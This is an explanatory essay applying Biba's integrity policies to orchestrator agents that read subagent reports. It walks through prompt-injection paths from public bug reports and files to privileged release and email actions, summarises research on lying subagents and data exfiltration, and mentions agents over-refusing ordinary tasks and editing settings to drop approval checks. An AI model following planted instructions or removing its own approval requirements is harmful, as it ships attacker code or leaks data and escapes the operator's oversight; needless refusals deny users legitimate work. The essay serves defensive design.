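# Biba integrity rules for AI orchestrators that read the output of subagents

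## Orchestrators, subagents and the meaning of integrity

The Biba integrity policies are a small set of rules for computer systems that hold both trustworthy and untrustworthy information. Kenneth Biba developed them in the 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a contractor to the US Air Force, and *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives their fullest early statement. Each policy specifies when a program with strong privileges may take in information from a less trustworthy source, and what happens to the program's own trust level if it does. The Air Force wanted such rules for large shared computers. The same problem now arises with AI agents because developers often let an agent with strong permissions act on text that agents with fewer permissions have gathered from sources that anyone can write to.

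### Agents, contexts and reports

A large language model takes text as input and produces text as output. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and acts on its output. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and a context. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as a web search or a command shell. The context is all the text the model receives before producing its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. On each turn, the program gives the model the whole context, and the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its inputs. If the output is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and starts the next turn.

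One agent can also serve as a tool for another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies this agent-as-tool pattern, in which a parent agent starts a child agent through a tool call and the child treats the parent as its user. The orchestrator is the agent that holds the strongest permissions, splits up the task and delegates parts of it. The agents it starts are subagents, which usually have fewer permissions. Developers use subagents partly to save room in the orchestrator's context. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or logs. The subagent works in its own context and hands back a report, which can be a summary, a file or a memory entry.

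In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the orchestrator receives the subagent's final message word for word, as the result of the tool call. The message joins the user's request in the orchestrator's context, and the model has no separate channel for each. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, treats this as the basic weakness of the technology. Models process trusted and untrusted material as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments they work on). Developers can put markers around the untrusted part, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them. Kim and colleagues add that every token of input can contribute to the output, so anything in the context may steer the next tool call.

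### A bug fix, a release and a planted sentence

For example, a software company might have an orchestrator, O, that can merge code and publish releases. O has two subagents, T and W. T runs tests on the company repository, which holds the source code. W reads public bug reports and web pages, and has no other powers. A manager types the request "fix the most urgent of our 40 open bugs and publish a release". O sends W to read the 40 reports and say which bug is most urgent, writes a fix, sends T to test it, and merges and publishes if the tests pass.

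Anyone can file a public bug report. Suppose one of the 40 describes a plausible crash and includes an instruction for whoever handles the bug to add a particular software package before the next release. W repeats the instruction in its report as if it were part of the fix, and O adds the package. The company ships an attacker's code to its customers, although the attacker had no direct contact with O and W could not change the product's code.

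This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it indirect when the text comes in through outside content like this, and direct when the user types it. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, where the planted text contains no command. A filter that searches for commands would miss such text. For example, an attacker might write that a trivial bug is destroying customer data, and O would fix the wrong bug.

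W can pass on an attacker's content even if it is neither malicious nor badly built. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, lists among the known failures cases where honest specialist agents pass attacker-controlled content to a privileged tool. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) calls the agents in such systems "confused deputies", an old term in computer security for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Trail of Bits found that hijacking could succeed even when individual agents had strong defences against injection, and even when they recognised the text as unsafe.

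Something close to the example happened to Cline, an open-source programming assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. The security researcher adnanthekhan showed in *Clinejection* that text in the title of a public report could make this agent run an attacker's commands. The attacker could then plant files in a shared store, wait for the release process to load them, and steal the publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised version using a publishing credential that Cline had failed to revoke. The AI Incident Database lists prompt injection as the reported cause, but the researcher called the sorting agent the most obvious way in, though not a certain one.

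### How often such attacks succeed

Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator above five specialists, and tested 14 attack routes on it in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. For each route they prepared 50 attack texts, reworking the ones that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Text planted in tool outputs worked in 43% of attempts, text passed between agents in 31%, and attacks on how the orchestrator coordinates the other agents in 28%. Attacks in which one agent's output corrupts the orchestrator's merging of results, the route most like W's report, also worked in 28% of attempts.

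With only 50 attempts, 28% means 14 successes, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 17% to 42%. Paul and Nandy tried only one system. Their three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024, and for each route they give the highest rate among the three, which raises every figure. The results are decent evidence that an attack can spread from a subagent to its orchestrator, but poor evidence of how often it would do so with a current model.

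Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. They divided the tools in AgentDojo, an existing set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions, among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. They tested each model on 949 cases that included an attack. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1, 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5.

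Those last two numbers show real progress against known attacks, but the attacks were a fixed set, so the results don't establish that better models are making rules like Biba's unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading a zero as general robustness, citing large-scale testing in which attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every frontier model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present, which probably makes it look more robust than it is, since an agent that declines to work is hard to hijack.

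Recent models look much weaker when a subagent lies to them. In *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor directed nine subagents across a pool of 188 tasks, and an attacker controlled one or more of them. The attacker tried to get the supervisor to involve a subagent in work outside its remit, for example by consulting the payment agent about an ordinary message. All six models tested were vulnerable, and the attack's success rate reached 93% with GPT-5.6-Sol as supervisor. With Gemini 3.6 Flash in every role, a bare claim to wider responsibilities worked 16% of the time, while forged records of past involvement worked 99% of the time. Unwanted involvement is a milder harm than a poisoned release, and a lying subagent is a stronger assumption than one that passes on what it read. Still, these supervisors accepted false claims about who was in charge of what, and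 a planted bug report can contain similar claims.

### What integrity means

MITRE bases its definition of integrity on the everyday meaning of the word. A person of integrity behaves consistently by some standard, whether or not the standard is good. Similarly, a part of a computer system has integrity if one can trust it to keep to a "well-defined code of behavior". Someone outside the system first judges that the part behaves properly, and the integrity policy is meant to stop others from corrupting it afterwards. O's code of behaviour might be to carry out the manager's requests and publish only what they call for. The planted sentence makes O break that code.

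Integrity differs from confidentiality, which concerns who may learn something. MITRE gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Anyone may read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single level of protection can express both requirements. The 40 bug reports are public, so a confidentiality rule would allow O to read all of them.

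An integrity level records how far one can trust that nobody has corrupted a thing, not whether its content is true. A stranger's bug report may be exactly right, and the manager may have asked for the release by mistake.

Authenticity of origin is the easiest of these to confuse with integrity, partly because cryptographers use "integrity" in a narrower sense. The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, as quoted in Alex's Notes' *Information Security Objectives*, defines data integrity as ensuring that nobody unauthorised has altered the information. A digital signature can show that W sent the report and that it arrived unchanged. W's report would pass that check even with the attacker's sentence in it. When Paul and Nandy added signatures to the messages between their agents, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs stayed at 43%. The rate for attacks through messages between agents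 fell from 31% to 2.8%. Signatures alone are unlikely to explain that drop, since a hijacked agent can still sign what it sends. The scheme also recorded each message's chain of contributors, which may explain part of it.

### Subjects, objects, levels and the reference monitor

MITRE divides a system into subjects, which process information, and objects, which hold it. A subject can observe an object, modify an object, or invoke another subject, which means requesting a service from it. A call that waits for an answer, such as O's calls to W and T, counts as two invocations, one in each direction. A subject observes information when testing it leads the subject into one state rather than another, a definition that fits language models well. So O observes W's report once the text is in O's context and can affect its next output, even if O has instructions to disregard any commands in the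 report.

Every subject and object has an integrity level, written *il*, and a higher level means more trust that nobody has corrupted it. MITRE graded objects by how much their sabotage could damage national security. It combined these grades with subject areas such as logistics, so some pairs of levels can't be ranked against each other. The software company needs only three numbered levels.

| Item | Kind | *il* | Role |
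|---|---|---|---|
| O, the orchestrator | subject | 2 | merges code, publishes releases |
| The user's request | object | 2 | sets the task |
| The release branch | object | 2 | holds the code that customers receive |
| T | subject | 1 | runs tests on the company repository |
| T's report | object | 1 | gives the test results |
| W | subject | 0 | reads bug reports and web pages |
| Public bug reports, web pages | object | 0 | open to any author |
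| W's report | object | 0 | names the most urgent bug |

MITRE assumed that someone had verified a program before it received a high level, and relied on that verification to catch faults inside the program. Nobody has verified a language model in this way, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component however it was trained. O has level 2 because its job requires it, and that level is only plausible while O's context contains no text from less trusted sources.

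MITRE also separates direct threats from indirect ones, comparing them to an assault with a knife and poison slipped into food. An attempt by W to write to the release branch would be a direct threat, which ordinary permissions would stop. W's report is an indirect threat. To block it, the system needs a record, at each access, of where the information first came from and what path it took.

The reference monitor does the blocking. It must check every access by a subject against the policy, allow or refuse it, resist tampering, and provably enforce the policy. For an agent, the natural place for the monitor is the program around the model, since that program runs the tool calls and controls what is added to the context. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews a subagent's final report before delivery, but a classifier can miss a cleverly worded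 attack. A monitor that enforces Biba's policies uses integrity levels instead of judging the report's content. It would therefore treat W's report the same way even if all 40 bug reports were honest.

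## The strict rule against reading down

Under Biba's strict integrity policy, O could never read W's report. The policy gives every subject and object a fixed level and blocks any access that would let less trusted information reach a more trusted place. It is one of three policies that MITRE set out in 1977 and, according to *Biba Model* (Millen, 2011), the one that became known as the Biba integrity policy. MITRE recommended it for the Air Force's system because it gave the greatest practicable protection and because a simple rule that applies everywhere is the easiest to enforce and certify.

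### The three axioms

Write s for a subject, x for an object and *il* for the integrity level.

| Axiom | Access | Condition | Short name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3.6 | s observes x | *il*(s) ≤ *il*(x) | no read down |
| A3.7 | s modifies x | *il*(x) ≤ *il*(s) | no write up |
| A3.8 | s₁ invokes s₂ | *il*(s₂) ≤ *il*(s₁) | no invoking up |

A subject may read only what is at its own level or above, change only what is at its own level or below, and request services only from subjects at its own level or below. MITRE treats invocation as a special case of modification because a call changes the state of the program that receives it, so A3.8 has the same form as A3.7.

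An access must satisfy the axioms, but satisfying them isn't enough to grant it. A3.7 would let O overwrite anything at level 2 or below, though O also needs ordinary permission to do so. If two levels can't be ranked, neither reading nor writing is allowed. Young's *Modeling Integrity* gives the example of a low-level subject covering areas A and B, which can neither read nor write a low-level object covering areas B and C.

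The policy is the mirror image of the Bell–LaPadula model, a military confidentiality policy that bars reading up and writing down so that secrets can't leak. A system can enforce both by keeping separate integrity and confidentiality labels and allowing an access only when both policies permit it.

### Why no chain of reads and writes leads upward

Theorem T3.2 rules out tampering through intermediaries, which would otherwise leave a ban on direct tampering with little effect. MITRE defines an information transfer path as a sequence of objects x₁, …, xₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ, where each sᵢ observes xᵢ and modifies xᵢ₊₁. The theorem states that if such a path exists under the strict policy, then *il*(xₙ₊₁) ≤ *il*(x₁), meaning that the last object's integrity level is no higher than the first's.

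Since sᵢ observes xᵢ, A3.6 gives *il*(sᵢ) ≤ *il*(xᵢ). Since sᵢ also modifies xᵢ₊₁, A3.7 gives *il*(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ *il*(sᵢ). So *il*(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ *il*(xᵢ), which means the integrity level never rises from one object to the next. Because ≤ is transitive, the last object on the path has an integrity level no higher than the first.

The attack on the software company is a path with two subjects: bug report, W, W's report, O, release branch. The axioms allow W to read the bug report (0 ≤ 0), W to write its report (0 ≤ 0), and O to write to the release branch (2 ≤ 2). They forbid the one remaining access, O reading W's report, because it would require 2 ≤ 0. Adding more agents between W and O would only change where the violation occurs, because on any path from level 0 to level 2 some subject has to read below its own level or write above it.

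The proof doesn't depend on what a subject does with what it reads, so it holds for a language model as well as for a payroll program. This also makes the rule blunt, because if O reads the report and later writes to the branch, that counts as a path even if the report didn't affect what O wrote.

MITRE acknowledges that the theorem also protects only the levels that someone assigned from outside, and that the policy has little effect on accidents. For example, if O misreads the manager's request and publishes the wrong version, the policy still permits every access.

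### Does the danger exist for orchestrators?

MITRE was mainly worried about Trojan horses, such as a borrowed library routine that sabotages the program that calls it. The case for applying the same rule to O rests on four premises:

1. W has read text that an attacker could have written.
2. W's report can carry the influence of that text.
3. O observes the report.
4. The attacker can therefore steer what O does.

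W reads public bug reports, so the first premise clearly holds for W. T is a harder case. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists automated test logs, package metadata, stored memories and other agents' messages among the sources an attacker may be able to write to. T reads test logs, and a test that loads an outside package may print whatever the package's author chose. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) points out that security tools scan the code of outside packages but not their documentation, which agents do read. So "T only reads our own repository" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, and level 1 seems about right. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts everything except the developer's instructions and the user's direct input as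 untrusted, which would put nearly every subagent at the lowest level.

Summarising does not reliably remove planted text. Dabirsiaghi tested a close relative of W's report, the summary that a programming agent writes of its own conversation when its context fills up. The planted text was a line made to look like the user's approval. In five agents that turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, the summary presented the line as a genuine user instruction 87–100% of the time. This never happened in four agents that keep each message's author in a separate field, but in some of them the planted command often survived in the summary, correctly attributed to a document. Preserving the record of where a sentence came from helps a lot, but the sentence can still reach whoever reads the summary.

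An attacker may be able to influence the orchestrator even if none of the attacker's text reaches it. Santos-Grueiro argues for tracking influence rather than characters, since untrusted text can determine which tool name is picked from a trusted list. If W reports only "bug 17", the text is harmless, but an attacker may still have picked the bug.

Such a report can't carry much information, though. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, gives the example of a subagent that reads a bug page and can answer only with one of three fixed words. The page then has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence per call. By the same arithmetic, a choice among 40 bugs carries at most about 5.3 bits. That is enough to waste a release on a trivial bug, but far too little to spell out the name of a malicious package. Strict integrity ignores this limit, because an integrity level reflects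 how far to trust a source, not how much information the source can pass on.

There is little doubt that O observes the report in the usual set-up, where the surrounding program pastes W's final message into O's context. But a developer can change this design, for example by storing the report where O can pass it on unread. The change has to be thorough. *L3M* notes that isolating the reader does not protect an agent that also fetches the page itself.

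Status messages also count as observations. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that use them. In one, a file contains a fake error message, according to which the file can only be read by running it. The subagent that opened the file passes the error on to the orchestrator, which tells another subagent to run the file.

The last premise, that an attacker can steer O, is true almost by design. O asks W which bug is most urgent to decide what to do next, so a report that couldn't steer O would be useless. The manager wants the report to influence only the choice of bug, but the axioms can't distinguish that influence from influence over anything else O does.

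A looser rule would rely on O, a capable model, to separate them itself, perhaps by noticing that a bug report shouldn't be naming packages or by asking another subagent for a second opinion. The evidence on second opinions is discouraging. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Each orchestrator had four subagents, three loyal to the user and one with a private goal, such as following an attack or ignoring a risk. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average (range 48% to 100%). Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

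These results probably overstate the danger from W, because a subagent with a bad goal is worse than an honest one that has read a bad page. Acting on the risky response also often did no damage. Kimi-K3 acted on it in 92.0% of the contradicted cases but had the lowest harm score of all 16 systems.

All four premises therefore hold for W as claims about what can happen. They don't cover how often it happens, so a developer who cares about average losses could reasonably find a total ban excessive. But MITRE was concerned with deliberate attacks on very important targets, where the attacker chooses when to attack and can keep trying.

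### Few permissions don't mean low integrity

A subagent's integrity level reflects who could have corrupted its reports, not what it has permission to do. Subagents with few permissions often have low integrity, because developers tend to send them to read untrusted material, but a subagent can have either one without the other.

Suppose the company adds a subagent P that can only read and answer questions about the written release policy, which is a level 2 document. P has fewer powers than T, but A3.6 lets O read P's reports if P runs at level 2 and the monitor keeps P away from anything at a lower level.

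The opposite case is a subagent with strong permissions and tainted inputs. In the system that Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, attacked, a database subagent could read private employee records whenever a privileged user was asking. The attacker had no such privilege but planted an instruction in the public part of the database. The attack then went as follows:

1. A privileged user asks a harmless question, and the subagent reads the planted text while looking up the answer.
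2. The subagent fetches employees' social security numbers and tells the orchestrator to send them to the attacker's address.
3. The orchestrator passes this on to a notification subagent, which sends the email.

At least one version of the attack succeeded against four of the five models tested. The access control worked as designed, opening the private records only in a privileged user's session. It failed to protect them because it checked the user's privileges but not which text had influenced the query.

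Taking permissions away from W is still worthwhile because it protects the company from W's actions. In the *L3M* example, the subagent that reads the bug page has no project files and no network access, so an attacker who hijacks it finds nothing to misuse. But an attacker can still hijack it through the page, so O should trust its answer no more than the page.

MITRE's method for assigning levels makes the two easy to confuse. It gives a subject the lowest level that is enough for its work, within the range that its user's trustworthiness allows. A developer following this method might put P at level 0, reasoning that P never changes anything important. O would then lose P's reports for no good reason, and the policy would no longer stop P from reading web pages. For a subagent that only produces a report, it makes more sense to start from the level of the subject that has to read it.

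Low integrity can come from a subagent's inputs, from its model, or from storage that others can write to. The inputs include whatever the subagent starts with. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) show in *When Child Inherits* that subagents can inherit malicious instructions along with their parent's memory. They demonstrated this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and confirmed it with models from five more vendors. Inheriting a memory is a way of observing it, so a subagent that starts with a copy of O's context is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy item in that context.

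The model can corrupt a report with no attacker involved. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies agents that summarise their own work to continue it. These agents add instructions nobody gave, then later treat them as their own memory. A model's name isn't good evidence of integrity. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, orchestrators obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. An attacker can forge such a label, so a subagent's integrity level should come from the operator's configuration, never from how the subagent describes itself.

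A report may sit in a shared file or memory store before O reads it. If W can write to that file, the file is at level 0, and A3.6 keeps O from reading it even if T wrote the contents. The attack path that adnanthekhan found in Cline went through such a shared store. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) ties a memory entry's authority to its origin and cites Biba's rules against reading down and writing up as a precursor to its design.

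### What happens to ordinary delegation

The manager's request goes badly under the strict policy.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O reads the manager's request | A3.6: 2 ≤ 2 | allowed |
| O starts W and asks which bug is most urgent | A3.8: 0 ≤ 2 | allowed |
| W reads the 40 bug reports | A3.6: 0 ≤ 0 | allowed |
| W writes its report | A3.7: 0 ≤ 0 | allowed |
| W hands control back to O | A3.8: 2 ≤ 0 | refused |
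| O reads W's report | A3.6: 2 ≤ 0 | refused |
| O starts T to test a fix | A3.8: 1 ≤ 2 | allowed |
| T reads the fix | A3.6: 1 ≤ 2 | allowed |
| T hands control back to O | A3.8: 2 ≤ 1 | refused |
| O reads T's report | A3.6: 2 ≤ 1 | refused |
| O publishes a release | A3.7: 2 ≤ 2 | allowed |

O can send work to subagents at lower levels but can't read their reports. It can't read the bug reports itself either, because they are also at level 0. O can still publish, but it can't find out which bug to fix or whether the tests passed. The rule keeps the attacker's package out of the product, but it also prevents the fix. Losing T's report may be harder to accept than losing W's, since T worked only on the company's own code, but A3.6 blocks reports from one level down just as it blocks those from two levels down.

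The refusals to hand back control occur because a call that waits for an answer counts as two invocations, one in each direction. MITRE therefore requires each party to have the right to invoke the other. For O and W, A3.8 requires both *il*(W) ≤ *il*(O) and *il*(O) ≤ *il*(W), so their levels must be equal. Ordinary delegation between different levels is therefore impossible, whatever the answer contains.

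MITRE also generally required that a caller not learn even whether its invocation had succeeded. Its design for Multics, the operating system that the Air Force wanted to secure, included a message store similar to an orchestrator's inbox, which could hold messages of several integrity levels. A process could take out only the messages at or above its own level, so W's report would stay unread.

In real agent software, the surrounding program, not W, wakes O up, and the company trusts that program. If the program resumed O after exactly an hour whatever W had done, nothing would violate A3.8. But programs usually resume O when W finishes, so W affects when O runs, and a hijacked W could send a signal by being slow or by crashing. The 1.6-bit limit in *L3M* likewise holds only if the timing and failures of a call reveal nothing extra. The leak is probably small enough for most designers to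 accept. A3.6 is the bigger obstacle, because it keeps O from reading the answer however O wakes up.

People who apply Biba to agents don't always mean the strict rule. Narisetty and colleagues state the rule as a ban on reading down unless the reader drops to the lower level. That is the low-water mark policy, another of the three policies from 1977, and it permits the read.

### Hierarchies that still work

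The strict rule still allows one-way delegation. After publishing, O could write a notice and start W to post it on the 40 public bug pages. O doesn't need an answer from W. This suits announcements, backups and clean-up jobs, where a failure does little harm or a person will notice it. O can't find out that W failed, so it can't respond to the failure.

Agents at the same level can call each other freely. If T ran at level 2, O could wait for its test results and read them. The company would then have to vouch for everything T reads, including outside packages and their logs, and the monitor would have to stop T from reading anything else. Changing T's label without changing what T reads would provide no protection. The same rule applies at level 0, where an orchestrator could direct ten copies of W and merge their findings into a ranking of the 40 bugs, but O couldn't read the ranking.

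Subagents can also read up. O could leave its plan in a level 2 file, and T and W could read their tasks from it. This is safe for integrity but not necessarily for confidentiality, since a hijacked W might post a private plan on the web. A separate confidentiality policy would have to prevent that.

With these pieces, the company could still get its release, but the manager would have to do W's job of reading the bug reports, choosing one and describing the crash in the request. O would then write the fix, T would test it at level 2, O would publish, and W would post the notices.

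MITRE expected programming difficulties to fade as users grew familiar with its policies, but it accepted that strict integrity would be too cumbersome for some environments. An orchestrator that needs answers from subagents like W is such an environment. Familiarity is unlikely to help, because O delegates the reading in order to get a report, and A3.6 forbids O to read that report.

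## The low-water mark and ring policies

The other two policies from 1977 let O read W's report. Under the low-water mark policy, reading the report lowers O's integrity level to that of the report, and O loses the right to publish. Under the ring policy, O keeps its level and is responsible for checking the report.

### How reading lowers the reader

MITRE adapted the low-water mark from a confidentiality scheme that tied a program's access to the most secret thing it had read. The integrity version depends instead on the least trustworthy thing a subject has read. The symbol *il*′(s) denotes the level of subject s just after an access.

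| Axiom | Access | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A3.1 | s observes x | *il*′(s) = min(*il*(s), *il*(x)) |
| A3.2 | s modifies x | *il*(x) ≤ *il*(s) |
| A3.3 | s₁ invokes s₂ | *il*(s₂) ≤ *il*(s₁) |

A3.2 and A3.3 have the same form as the strict policy's bans on writing up and invoking up, but here a subject's level can fall over time, though it can never rise. If two levels can't be ranked, the minimum is the highest level below both. A subject covering areas A and B that reads an object covering B and C therefore ends up covering only B.

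Theorem T3.1 guarantees, as the strict policy's theorem does, that the last object on an information transfer path has a level no higher than the first. After sᵢ observes xᵢ, A3.1 ensures that the level of sᵢ is no higher than *il*(xᵢ). The level can't rise again, so when sᵢ later modifies xᵢ₊₁, A3.2 gives *il*(xᵢ₊₁) ≤ *il*(sᵢ) ≤ *il*(xᵢ). Repeating this step along the path proves the theorem. The proof assumes that each access finishes before the next one starts, and that each subject on the path reads before it writes.

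Suppose O starts the manager's job by having T run the existing tests, to make sure the code works before anyone changes it.

| Step | Check | O's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| O reads the manager's request | A3.1: min(2, 2) | 2 |
| O starts T to run the existing tests | A3.3: 1 ≤ 2, allowed | 2 |
| O reads T's report | A3.1: min(2, 1) | 1 |
| O starts W and asks which bug is most urgent | A3.3: 0 ≤ 1, allowed | 1 |
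| O reads W's report | A3.1: min(1, 0) | 0 |
| O writes a fix in a new level 0 file | A3.2: 0 ≤ 0, allowed | 0 |
| O starts T to test the fix | A3.3: 1 ≤ 0, refused | 0 |
| O publishes a release | A3.2: 2 ≤ 0, refused | 0 |

(The table assumes that the surrounding program wakes O when a subagent finishes, because A3.3 would forbid T and W to do so.)

O gets further than under the strict policy, since it knows which bug to fix and can write the fix. But it lost the right to publish as soon as it read T's report, because the release branch is at level 2. By the end O can't ask T to test the fix either. If the monitor made an exception and let T read the level 0 file, T would fall to level 0 too.

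The low-water mark policy works better for tasks that end in a document. If the manager had asked only for a written ranking of the 40 bugs, O could read W's report, fall to level 0 and write the ranking in a level 0 file. Strict integrity would have blocked the read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar division for agents that have read outside content. The agent may still summarise, classify and analyse, but the program around it denies high-risk actions or asks for approval.

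Tasks like the manager's are harder because the action depends on the untrusted material. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, analyses an agent that pays a bill containing a planted request for a second payment to the attacker. Taking away the payment tool when the agent first reads untrusted text stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from paying the legitimate bill. A narrower rule that lets the agent pay only the user's known billers allows that payment, but it wouldn't stop planted text from getting a known biller paid twice.

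Lowering an agent's level must also stop it from changing anything that could restore its powers. Dongol models an attack on GitHub Copilot in which a comment in a source file made the agent change a settings file so that it no longer had to ask before running commands. Withdrawing the agent's approval to run commands isn't enough, because the agent can still edit the file and restore that approval. In Biba's terms, a file that grants level 2 powers must be at level 2.

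### The order of reads and actions

Suppose the manager asks O to publish a finished release and to rank the open bugs. The monitor allows both if O publishes first, but refuses the release if O reads W's report first. Allowing the release in the first case doesn't weaken the protection, because O publishes before any of the attacker's text can reach it. But the same request can succeed or fail depending on which task O does first.

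The lowering must also take effect in time. Dongol uses a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to compare three small agents that each read an email and a secret. The attacker may choose when the model obeys an instruction in the email. The agents differ in when they lock their tools:

- An agent that locks them before reading the email is safe.
- An agent that locks them between the email and the secret can still send out what it already had in memory.
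- An agent that locks them after reading both can send out the secret as well.

A single tool call can both read and act, which breaks the proof's assumption that accesses are separate. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A monitor that checks the call against the agent's label beforehand allows it, because the monitor records the read only after the email has gone. The paper's monitor computes the label that the call would produce and checks the call against that. The same fix would also work for a tool that downloads a package list and publishes a release in one step.

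Once O's integrity level has fallen, further reading can't raise it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for their own system, and it follows from A3.1, since adding items to a set can't raise its minimum. MITRE saw no way to recover short of "reinitializing the subject". For O, that means discarding the context and starting again with only the manager's request in it.

Restoring an agent's permissions without clearing its context doesn't work. One of Dongol's agents runs in a loop and gets its tools back at the start of each round, while the planted text is still in its context. It fails every security property in the study. Starting a fresh session each round fixes this. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, an agent likewise regains its powers only after a context reset or a decision from outside the model.

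An agent can start a new context very quickly, so restarting is probably less of a burden than it was for a long-running process in 1977. But the new O doesn't know which bug to fix. The old O can't leave it a note, because a level 0 subject can write only at level 0, and the new O would fall to level 0 by reading the note. So O can't have both the contents of W's report and the right to publish. The same limit applies to saved sessions, because O has to resume at level 0 if the checkpoint contains W's report. *ClawMMU* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, points out that restoring a checkpoint brings back old state, a case that earlier label-tracking operating systems did not face.

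### Biba's objections and two variants

MITRE described the low-water mark policy's behaviour as "rather disagreeable". Each read can reduce what a subject may change, which makes general-purpose programs awkward to write. A subject can accidentally disrupt its own work by reading something that removes its access to a file it will need later. MITRE judged that the policy protected about as well as strict integrity, but that the changing levels made it undesirable in practice.

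Kravchenko and colleagues make much the same complaint about agents, that one untrusted read can permanently strand their later work. They keep the lowering but warn the agent first. If a call would lower the agent's label, the agent must either explicitly accept this before the call runs or hand the read to a separate branch, whose label is lowered instead. O would get the warning before it opened W's report, while it could still publish anything that was ready.

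MITRE also considered lowering objects. In this variant a subject may write to anything, but the object then falls to the writer's level if that is lower:

*il*′(x) = min(*il*(s), *il*(x))

O could therefore publish after reading W's report, and the release branch would fall from level 2 to level 0. Customers would still receive the attacker's package. The only benefit is that anyone who checked the branch's level would see that something untrusted might have affected it. MITRE rejected the variant because it doesn't prevent improper changes, and because careless subjects could reduce every subject and object to the lowest level.

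The variant makes more sense for new objects, which have no higher level to lose. *ClawMMU* gives each memory entry that an agent derives from other entries the lowest authority among its inputs, and describes this as the classical low-water mark policy. If O wrote a note after reading W's report, the note would start at level 0, and no trusted content would be lost.

A third version of the low-water mark enforces nothing. Every subject and object has a second value, its current corruption level *cl*, which falls by the same rules:

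- when s observes x, *cl*′(s) = min(*cl*(s), *cl*(x));
- when s modifies x, *cl*′(x) = min(*cl*(s), *cl*(x)).

After the attack, the release branch would still have integrity level 2 but a corruption level of 0. The corruption level is the lowest level of any information that could have influenced the branch, and a detailed trace of O's actions might show that the actual influence was smaller. MITRE thought such an audit could help administrators in friendly environments where enforcement was impractical, but warned that it would alert them only after the damage was done. For the software company, it would at least narrow down which releases to inspect once someone found a malicious bug report.

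### The ring policy and its demand on the reader

The ring policy has two axioms:

- A3.4: s may modify x only if *il*(x) ≤ *il*(s).
- A3.5: s₁ may invoke s₂ only if *il*(s₂) ≤ *il*(s₁).

Under the ring policy, levels are fixed and any subject may observe any object. The name comes from the protection rings in Multics hardware. MITRE called the policy a viable alternative where strict integrity was too cumbersome. The policy still blocks direct sabotage, so W can't write to the release branch, but it doesn't by itself protect against indirect sabotage, such as a planted sentence in W's report.

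An orchestrator that reads every report and keeps its permissions effectively follows the ring policy, even if its developer doesn't know Biba's work. According to Kim and colleagues, this was the default in 2025, when an agent could call any of its tools at any time, even if an attacker might be controlling it. In the software company, ordinary permissions serve the same purpose as A3.4, and nothing restricts what O reads.

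But MITRE required a subject with this freedom to validate what it reads, since nothing outside the subject stops it from reading corrupt data. Some form of program verification must also show that the subject validates data reliably. An orchestrator doesn't meet these requirements if its developer has simply pasted the subagents' reports into its context.

The three policies require different levels of trust in O. Strict integrity assumes that O behaves properly as long as it reads nothing less trusted than itself. The low-water mark policy treats O as if an attacker might control it once it reads less trusted data. The ring policy assumes that O behaves properly whatever it reads, which is by far the strongest assumption.

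MITRE's plan for the Multics kernel, the protected core of the operating system, shows how a trusted program can check less trusted input. The kernel has to accept arguments from less trusted programs. It would copy each argument into its own memory, so that the caller couldn't change it after the check. It would then confirm that the caller had access to the data and that the kernel's specification allowed the value. This works because the specification defines which values are acceptable, and because the kernel's designers planned to prove the code correct against it.

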